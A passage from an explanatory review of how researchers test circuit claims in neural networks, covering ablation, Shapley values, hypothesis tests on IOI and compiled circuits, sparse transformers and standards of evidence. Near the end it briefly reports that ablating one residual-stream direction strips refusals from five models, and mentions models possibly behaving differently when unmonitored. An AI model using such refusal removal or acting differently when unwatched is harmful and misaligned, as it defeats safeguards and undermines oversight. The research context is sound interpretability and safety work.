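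When they silenced neurons one at a time, neuron 0 hardly seemed to matter. But when they cut connections one at a time, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 back to itself, which lets the neuron inhibit itself. Cutting this connection did more harm than silencing the neuron, even though silencing the neuron also removes the connection. Without this inhibition, the neuron probably sends misleading signals, which may be worse for the network than no signals at all.

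Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

Shapley value = average of (score with the part − score without it)

The average is over groups of other parts that are still working, built up from 1,000 random orderings. The values of all the parts add up to the network's full score of 337, so a neuron worth 80 points would account for about 24% of it. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network.

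A Shapley value corrects the ranking but does not show how parts work together. For example, if two components feed an OR gate with an output of 0 or 1, each adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each has a value of 0.5. The values are the same for an AND gate, where each component adds 1 only if it is added second. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also measured pairs, and found a handful in which a second lesion restored performance that the first had disrupted. Because their network evolved, they had no design to compare their results with. Their experiment shows that removing components one at a time can miss effects that appear when components are removed in combination, but it does not show that the measure based on combinations gives the right answer.

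### Three hypothesis tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits, two of which could be compared with a known design. Those two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a sequence, and the other calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained transformers.

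Each of their strict tests begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data make it implausible.

- Equivalence: the null is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The circuit's chance of winning has to be within 0.1 of one half. The test counts how often each one wins.
- Independence: the null is that, once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on a prompt is unrelated to the intact model's score. The test shuffles the pairing of the two sets of scores many times and checks whether the true pairing shows a stronger relationship than the shuffled ones.
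- Minimality: the null is that a given connection matters, meaning that removing it changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless connection would, in over 90% of comparisons. To obtain useless connections, the test adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the connections it introduced.

In all three, a circuit passes if the data give no reason to reject the null.

| Circuit | Where it came from | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
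|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of x's | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Discovered in a toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a description of Python code) | Discovered in a toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Discovered in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Discovered in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

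The tests therefore accept two circuits known to be right, but this does not show that they would reject a wrong one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. With few enough prompts, even a poor circuit would pass both tests.

The equivalence test also does not measure the size of a difference. A circuit that scores 0.1 above the model on half the prompts and 5 below it on the other half would pass, while one that scores 0.1 below the model on every prompt would fail.

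The minimality test can reject a correct circuit, because it would label both connections into an OR gate unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality avoids this problem. A compiled program may not contain spare routes, so success on two such programs is no evidence that the test works on circuits that have them. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those connections may be useless, and others may be backups.

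A discovered circuit could fail the strict tests without being arbitrary. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each discovered circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than knocking out random connections outside that circuit.

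In the knockout tests, however, replacing the entire model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage on the IOI and later-year tasks than replacing only the circuit's. A likely reason is that replacing everything produces an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit leaves the model with contradictory signals. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead. They conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

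*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Shi and colleagues, separates several versions of minimality. The weakest requires only one component whose removal breaks the circuit, and a stronger one requires this of every component. Even a circuit that meets the stronger version might contain a smaller one that works just as well. For example, if one component raises the answer's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing either alone changes the output, but removing both does not. The strongest version requires the circuit to have the fewest components of any circuit that passes.

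### Wrong circuits that pass both tests

An incomplete circuit can still pass the standard tests of necessity and sufficiency. Researchers can catch this by patching the rest of the network as well as the circuit, which gives four scores.

| Score | Prompt | Activations replaced | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Clean values in the circuit | The clean answer returns |
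| Necessity | Clean | Corrupted values in the circuit | The clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Clean values everywhere else | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | Clean | Corrupted values everywhere else | The clean answer remains |

(Completeness here is simpler than the criterion that Wang and colleagues proposed, and independence is not the statistical test that Shi and colleagues used.)

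Tests of necessity and completeness both combine a clean background with a circuit that should lack the clean information. To test necessity, the researcher fixes the circuit's activations and lets the other components respond to them, and to test completeness, the researcher does the reverse.

Suppose A feeds B, B produces the answer, and a researcher claims that the circuit is B alone. Restoring B brings the answer back and corrupting B destroys it, so the claim passes the first two tests. But restoring A on the corrupted prompt also brings the answer back, and corrupting A on the clean prompt also destroys it, because B recomputes its output from A. The claim therefore fails on completeness and independence. The claim that the circuit is A alone also passes the first two tests and fails the other two, and only the circuit containing both A and B passes all four.

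The same thing happens in trained networks. In 2026, researchers enumerated every subcircuit of a tiny network that had learned XOR. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity. A single set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence, but several choices of connections between those neurons scored equally well, so the tests identified the neurons and not their connections. The four scores also need a limit on circuit size, because the whole network passes automatically.

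We can know that a network computes XOR without knowing how. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a similar network, and nobody could say in advance which of them, if any, the network actually used.

### Implanting a circuit

A compiled transformer has a known mechanism, but its weights look nothing like those that ordinary training produces. To get closer to a natural network, the InterpBench benchmark implants the compiled circuit in a second transformer by training. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how this works while adding new cases to the benchmark:

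1. Compile a program with Tracr, which gives a transformer and its correct circuit.
2. Train another transformer to implement the same computation, using swaps of activations between inputs. Training rewards it for responding to each swap as the program would, and for not responding to swaps in components outside the circuit.
3. Check that the trained transformer gives the program's answers on new inputs.

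Of 30 candidate programs, 21 produced transformers that failed the last check and one took too long to compile, leaving eight. These may well be the easiest programs to implant, so a method that does well on them may not have been tested on hard cases. The training procedure also defines the correct circuit by its response to swapped activations, which could favour tests that use the same kind of swap.

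Even a known program doesn't always determine a single correct circuit. For the share-of-x's task, Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depended on the type of ablation.

Tests with known answers have also exposed a weakness in circuit tracing, which describes a model by training a more readable replacement for some of its parts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the type of replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps, the replacement can reproduce the model's behaviour by adding up one-step shortcuts, leaving out the intermediate steps. A bias towards shortcuts casts more doubt on some of Lindsey and colleagues' findings than on others. It might exaggerate the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it would not create the two-step route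 through "Texas", which interventions on the original model also supported.

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train networks whose circuits are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

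They chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part was frozen at its average over the general training text. These averages contain no information about what kind of word comes next, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit, so this test is more demanding.

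The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall prediction accuracy. Running a circuit alone preserved performance on its task, and removing it from the model severely reduced that performance. Gao and colleagues then spent about a day on each of three circuits working out what its parts did.

The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these parts and the rest of the network.

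A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list averages 1/10, or 0.10, and a list within a list averages 2/10, or 0.20, so the circuit can tell them apart. But after 40 tokens, the list within a list averages only 2/40, or 0.05, so the circuit closes only one bracket.

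The full model made this mistake when Gao and colleagues tested it on longer lists. This is better evidence of how the circuit works than the ablations, which would have given much the same result if the same parts had counted brackets in some other way. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also made the mistake. They may use the same method, although long lists could be hard for other reasons.

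*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates the main results but presents evidence that these circuits do not match the models' "true computations". Such a mismatch can happen because the search rewards a circuit for being small and doing the task well, not for doing it the way the model does. The long-list experiment partly addresses this concern for the bracket circuit, since the mistake occurred in the full model, but it does not support the other circuits.

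Studying one task at a time also raises the Donkey Kong problem again. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues checked whether the parts of their circuits had the same meaning across all the training text, and found that only some did.

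### Do the results carry over to large models?

We usually learn more from a method's failure on a toy system than from its success. If a method accepts the wrong circuit in a network with a handful of neurons, we have little reason to trust it in a network with billions of weights. Some problems, such as the misleading dissociations that Bullinaria found, are exceptions because they mostly affect very small networks.

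A test that works on a compiled program may still fail on a language model. Redundancy, self-repair and components that serve many tasks cause much of the difficulty in language models, and a compiled program may have none of them. Shi and colleagues' results fit this concern, since the compiled circuits passed every test, those from toy transformers passed some, and those from GPT-2 small passed none. But these results have at least three possible explanations. The tests may be too strict for a network with backups, the published circuits may contain errors, or GPT-2 may not perform these tasks with a small circuit at all. Researchers could help separate these explanations by implanting a program with two redundant routes in a network. They would know that both routes belonged to the circuit, so they could see whether a test wrongly rejected one.

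Testing on one toy network is also not enough, because networks trained on the same task can differ internally. Only one of the three small networks that Quirke trained on the same task formed a strong signal for the operation. Adding noise to the XOR network's training inputs changed how closely its subcircuits followed the full network on unfamiliar inputs, although the networks trained with and without noise had learned the same function.

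A specific prediction may carry over from sparse to ordinary transformers more easily than a test score. Gao and colleagues did not need to find a bracket circuit in the ordinary transformers to learn that long lists caused errors in them. So far they have tried this only on transformers about as capable as their sparse ones, and they report that sparse models are still hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

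## Which standard of proof should a circuit claim meet?

Researchers can accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what the results prove, because nobody has settled how much evidence a circuit claim needs. Several groups have proposed rules for matching claims to evidence, some with numerical thresholds. Other researchers would judge a finding mainly by whether people can use it.

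### Three kinds of claim

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a scheme from computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Its main example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its refusals.

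| Kind of claim | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur with refusals? | An observer can predict refusals from the activations | Whether the model uses them to decide |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
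| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal on that prompt | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

Ablation and activation patching are interventions. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful patch shows that changing certain components shifts the output on average over the tested prompts, but not that those components are "the mechanism", because other components might have the same effect.

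In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half the claims were judged to be open to a stronger reading than the experiments supported. That figure depends on how people read certain verbs. For example, the study counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but acknowledges that such wording may just be a convention of the field. Biologists had a similar argument about the word "sufficient".

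Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (a separate paper with the same short title), audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such sections, although some of the other counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. One assumption in the IOI study, for example, is that a head's average output carries no information about which name repeats.

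### Can researchers verify necessity?

Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, and describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In medicine this is a real obstacle. A patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and not take it, so doctors compare groups of patients and learn an average effect. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with the same weights, and remove a component the second time. Joshi and colleagues' own formula for necessity compares exactly these two runs:

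output on prompt x with S set to zero ≠ output on prompt x

where S is the set of components. For one prompt and one replacement value, then, researchers can simply measure whether S was necessary. If the model picks its words at random, they can compare the logits instead.

The difficulty is deciding what "without S" means, since each kind of ablation gives a different alternative to compare with the normal run. The researcher also has to decide what else may change. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, but by 0.85 when they also stopped the eight published backups from responding. Both numbers are correct measurements of different effects. Joshi and colleagues similarly write that a necessity claim requires a model of what stays fixed.

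Some counterfactuals are about concepts rather than activations, such as whether GPT-2 small would have answered "John" if it had not noticed that "John" repeats. No setting of the activations is defined as "not noticing", so the answer depends on how someone interprets the heads. The blog post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* objects to causal standards because someone has to choose the variables before causal inference can begin, and that choice is subjective. The objection is much weaker against a claim about head 9.9, whose output the model's code defines exactly, than against a claim about "noticing".

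Rerunning a prompt also doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts, or whether a different set of components could perform the same task. Researchers can address the first question by sampling more prompts, but they have to test other sets of components to answer the second.

### Relevance, role and organisation

Hu and colleagues divide intervention claims more finely. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the mechanism's organisation is how these roles depend on one another.

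They advise establishing a component's role by stating the operation it performs and working out which predictions distinguish that account from its rivals, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. This is a better rule than the one in Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, which holds that ablation cannot, even in principle, show what a component represents. A planned set of interventions can show this even though a single ablation can't. For example, Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal and the name signal separately and learned which of the two the S-Inhibition heads mostly carry.

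Hu and colleagues illustrate organisation with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons in a frontal area on both sides of the brain fired in a pattern that predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its pattern returned soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. So either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Recording alone would have shown that both sides carry the plan, but not that each can restore it in the other.

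A list of correctly labelled heads could still be wrong about how the circuit is organised. For example, labelling the Backup Name Movers simply as "name movers" would be roughly right for some of them, but would omit that they contribute more when the main Name Movers are missing.

### Graded verdicts

Mechanistic Validity, the unsigned online framework behind the *Case Study* of the IOI circuit, gives each claim one of the five grades set out in its *Verdicts*.

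| Grade | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the components does more harm than removing a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The components also produce the behaviour by themselves, their effect is specific, and the result replicates |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or another model size |
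| Validated | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction, and have tested where the explanation stops working |

Two other verdicts apply to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it cannot distinguish from a rival claim. A claim must meet every condition for a grade, so excellent evidence of one kind cannot make up for a missing test of another. *Case Study* grades the IOI circuit as causally suggestive and close to the next grade. The circuit had passed necessity and sufficiency tests under one kind of ablation, but nobody had compared its effects on related tasks or reported a confidence interval for the 87% recovery.

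This system is useful because it shows researchers which experiment to run next. But it is too strict in requiring necessity for every grade above "proposed". If two components feed an OR gate, removing either one alone does no harm, so a claim about one of them could never rise above the lowest grade, even if researchers knew exactly what it computed.

The Name Movers come close to this case. Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* defines

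necessity = (score of the intact model − score after ablation) / score of the intact model

and sets the pass mark at 0.10, provided that a random set of the same size scores below 0.05. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the three Name Movers gives 0.28 / 2.57, or 0.11, which is barely a pass. Removing them together with the eight backups gives 0.51.

*Internal Validity* lists a necessity of about 0.87 for the Name Movers and describes a fall in the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46. This looks like a mistake, because in Wang and colleagues' study 0.46 was the gap between the full model and the whole circuit running alone, which is a test of sufficiency.

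*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes automating part of this kind of review. Its tool uses a language model to check whether a written explanation gives evidence for each item on a checklist. Such a tool could detect that a paper has no random control, but it would probably miss a number taken from the wrong experiment.

#### Why 70%?

For sufficiency, Mechanistic Validity requires a circuit to recover at least 70% of the behaviour. It calls this a standard threshold but gives no source. The three published circuits listed alongside it recovered 87%, 89.5% and 93%. These results don't show that circuits above 70% are correct more often than circuits below it. Showing that would require scoring many correct and incorrect circuits in networks with known designs and finding which threshold separates them best.

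The same percentage can also mean different things. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, 70% of the full logit difference is about 2.5, which puts the odds in favour of the right name at 12 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model. A circuit could therefore pass a 70% threshold even though the odds had fallen by about two thirds, and it might still get almost every prompt right. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation, so the same circuit can pass with one ablation and fail with another.

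He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how much a threshold can affect the result. They used pairs of IOI prompts that differ in which name repeats. They replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those from the other prompt, and counted a success if the model then ranked the other prompt's answer above the original one. In GPT-2 small, they tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs.

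| Number of heads allowed | Success rate of the best set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 99.7% |

The smallest sufficient set has three heads at a pass mark of 70% or 90%, and four at 91%. He et al. ran the same test on five models with GPT-2 small's design, trained from different random starting points. Raising the pass mark from 90% to 91% also adds a head to the smallest set in two of those models.

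The three heads in GPT-2 small's best set (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are all S-Inhibition heads, not Name Movers. One likely reason is that changing the S-Inhibition signal redirects the Name Movers and their backups together, while changing the Name Movers leaves the backups following the old signal. The test also replaces outputs only at the last token, so it cannot detect heads that act earlier in the sentence. A "smallest sufficient set" in this sense is the smallest set of heads through which someone can control the answer, which is not the same as the set of components that produce it.

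Barez and colleagues also ask whether a finding is stable when the random seed changes. The three-head result fails this test because all five retrained models needed only two heads at the 90% mark. Each pair had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The models may share an organisation that different heads carry out, but He and colleagues did not work out what these heads do.

A score close to the threshold is also hard to classify. Researchers usually estimate a success rate from a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure wrongly passed a set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. He and colleagues' alternative keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough to limit false claims to 5%. It took a median of 93,916 interventions to certify the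 three heads in GPT-2 small, which exceed the 90% threshold by only half a point. For a retrained model whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, it took 391. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses the related problem of researchers looking at results as they arrive and changing their tests in response.

### Explanations that can replace part of the model

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set a standard for an explanation of the whole computation, not only for a list of components. The researcher writes the explanation as a program whose steps match stages of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's terms, such as "this clause contains A or B", and another translates them back into activations. The program then has to pass four tests:

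1. Given the network's actual state before a stage, the program's step predicts the state after it.
2. Running the program from the prompt onwards predicts the state after every stage.
3. Replacing one stage of the network with the program's step leaves the answer unchanged.
4. Replacing every stage up to a given point leaves the answer unchanged.

For each test, Palumbo and colleagues report ε, the share of inputs on which the program fails. Errors accumulate across steps, so testing each step separately is not enough. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 50%, and with 20 such steps it could be wrong on every input.

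They applied the tests to a small transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies a ten-clause logical formula. They concluded that the model's first block groups the symbols into clauses and its second tries out assignments. Thirty-four neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and strong activity in any one of them makes the model answer "satisfiable".

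Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron becomes active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed description uses a decision tree, in which some assignments can also make a neuron less active.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the model's answer when it replaces the first stages |
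|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% of formulas | 0.3% |
| Detailed | 18.2% of formulas | 1.3% |

(These are upper confidence limits.) The simple description is worse at predicting what happens inside the network but better at preserving its answers, so a researcher who checked only the output would have preferred it. Any one of 34 neurons can trigger the answer, so an error about one of them often doesn't change the output. The output is therefore a poor guide to whether the explanation describes the neurons correctly.

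Results under this standard still depend on the researcher's choices. To get these low error rates, Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to a higher value than the threshold they used to decide whether a neuron was active. Without that increase, substitution changed 13.5% of answers for the simple description and 24.9% for the detailed one. They also tested a published explanation of a network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. One way of grouping the network's internal values gave an error of 0.03%, while rounding the values at one stage to a single decimal place gave 100%.

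The equivalent test for a head such as 9.9 would be to find which name it attends to, build a vector for that name, and replace the head's output with that vector. If the explanation is right, the model's answers should hardly change. Wang and colleagues checked the head's weights and found that it could copy names this way, but they did not run the model with such a substitute.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then check it on models they had set aside. This guards against adjusting an explanation until it fits. Palumbo and colleagues' tests guard against this only if the researcher keeps the test inputs separate.

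### Is usefulness enough?

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose tasks that stand in for a real goal and judge their methods by results on those tasks. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* recounts that Leo Gao instead defends the search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he hopes deeper understanding will still apply when models change.

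The pragmatists have a good case when the goal is narrow. Someone monitoring a model for signs of deception needs activations that reliably predict deception, whether or not they cause it. An engineer editing a fact needs the model to give the new answer however the question is phrased, without changing its unrelated answers. The results on causal tracing suggest that knowing exactly where the model stored the fact might not even help.

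Work on refusals by He and colleagues shows that a result can be useful without a full explanation. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests, removing a single direction from the residual stream cut refusals to at most 1.4%. Between 120 and 200 live tests per model were enough to certify that such a direction exists. A developer can conclude that anyone able to change the model's activations can remove its refusals, although the result doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

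Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite edits that revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) that fail on new kinds of data. A pragmatist can answer that harder stand-in tasks would have caught these failures, but that helps only when researchers can build such tasks. They may have no realistic way to test how a model will behave in a rare emergency, or when its input indicates that nobody is monitoring it. They then need some other reason to believe that what they saw in the laboratory will continue, and an accurate account of the mechanism can provide one.

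The two sides agree more than they appear to. Joshi and colleagues themselves propose different requirements for different uses. Sorting activations into two classes requires only a description that distinguishes the classes. Steering requires finding the right group of dimensions, and editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else in that group.

### Four claims about the Name Movers

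Wang and colleagues' label "Name Movers" implies that these heads copy the indirect object to the output. The table distinguishes that claim from three others researchers might make about the same heads, using results from Wang's, Gong's and Vaidyanathan's teams.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| They affect the answer | An intervention changes the logit difference more than the same intervention on matched heads | Good. Denoising head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads |
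| They belong to the circuit | The effect reaches the output by the proposed route, remains when backups cannot hide it, and is larger than the effect on related tasks | Good on the first two points. Path patching shows a direct effect on the logits, and removing the Name Movers does far more harm once the backups are gone. Specificity is doubtful, since they also affect repeated random tokens |
| With the other 23 published heads, they are the whole circuit | The circuit works alone, responds to further removals as the full model does, and has no equally good rival | Poor. It recovers 87% alone, but some removals produce gaps almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, and it leaves out the MLP blocks by design |
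| They copy the indirect object | The heads read a name and write the same name, a substitute that does only this can replace them, and the account predicts the results of new swaps | Good for copying a name, poor for copying the indirect object as such |

In the last row, the claim itself needs correcting. Patching the S-Inhibition heads made the model prefer "John", although "Mary" was still the indirect object of the sentence. The Name Movers probably copied the name that the patch had steered them towards. It would be more accurate to say that they copy whichever name they attend to, and that on ordinary IOI prompts other heads usually direct them to the indirect object.

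These claims also do not have to be established in a fixed order. The evidence that head 9.9 copies names is better than the evidence for the whole circuit, and it does not depend on having found every other component of the circuit. Mechanistic Validity's rule that a claim is only as strong as its weakest evidence makes sense for a complete explanation, but it is too strict for a claim about one head.

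#### What each claim costs to test

| Claim | Cost | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects | One run per component and prompt, or minutes for every head of GPT-2 small | Deciding where to look, and finding places to steer |
| Belongs to the circuit | The same runs again with matched controls, other tasks and combined removals | Disabling a behaviour without damaging others |
| Whole circuit | Rises steeply with the number of combinations | Assurance that the behaviour has no other route |
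| Performs this role | Often few runs, but days of a researcher's time and new prompts designed for the purpose | Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs |

The table leaves out monitoring because it may not require any of these claims. A monitor can rely on a component that has no effect on the answer, as long as the component's activity keeps predicting the behaviour.

He and colleagues provide the best figures on how the number of interventions needed to test a claim depends on the type of claim. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they tested 223 claims that some set of at most a given number of heads is sufficient, and certified 220. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 live interventions. Finding one sufficient set is enough to prove such a claim, and the researchers predicted the number of interventions fairly well from a pilot study.

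Showing that no smaller set works requires rejecting every smaller set. Rejecting all single heads took roughly a thousand interventions per model, while rejecting all pairs took between about 112,000 and 331,000. Most pairs needed only two tests, because a set that works at least 90% of the time would fail both at most 1% of the time. In a model with 336 heads, testing all 6.3 million triplets twice each would take about 12.5 million interventions, and would rule out only sets of three heads whose outputs change at the last token.
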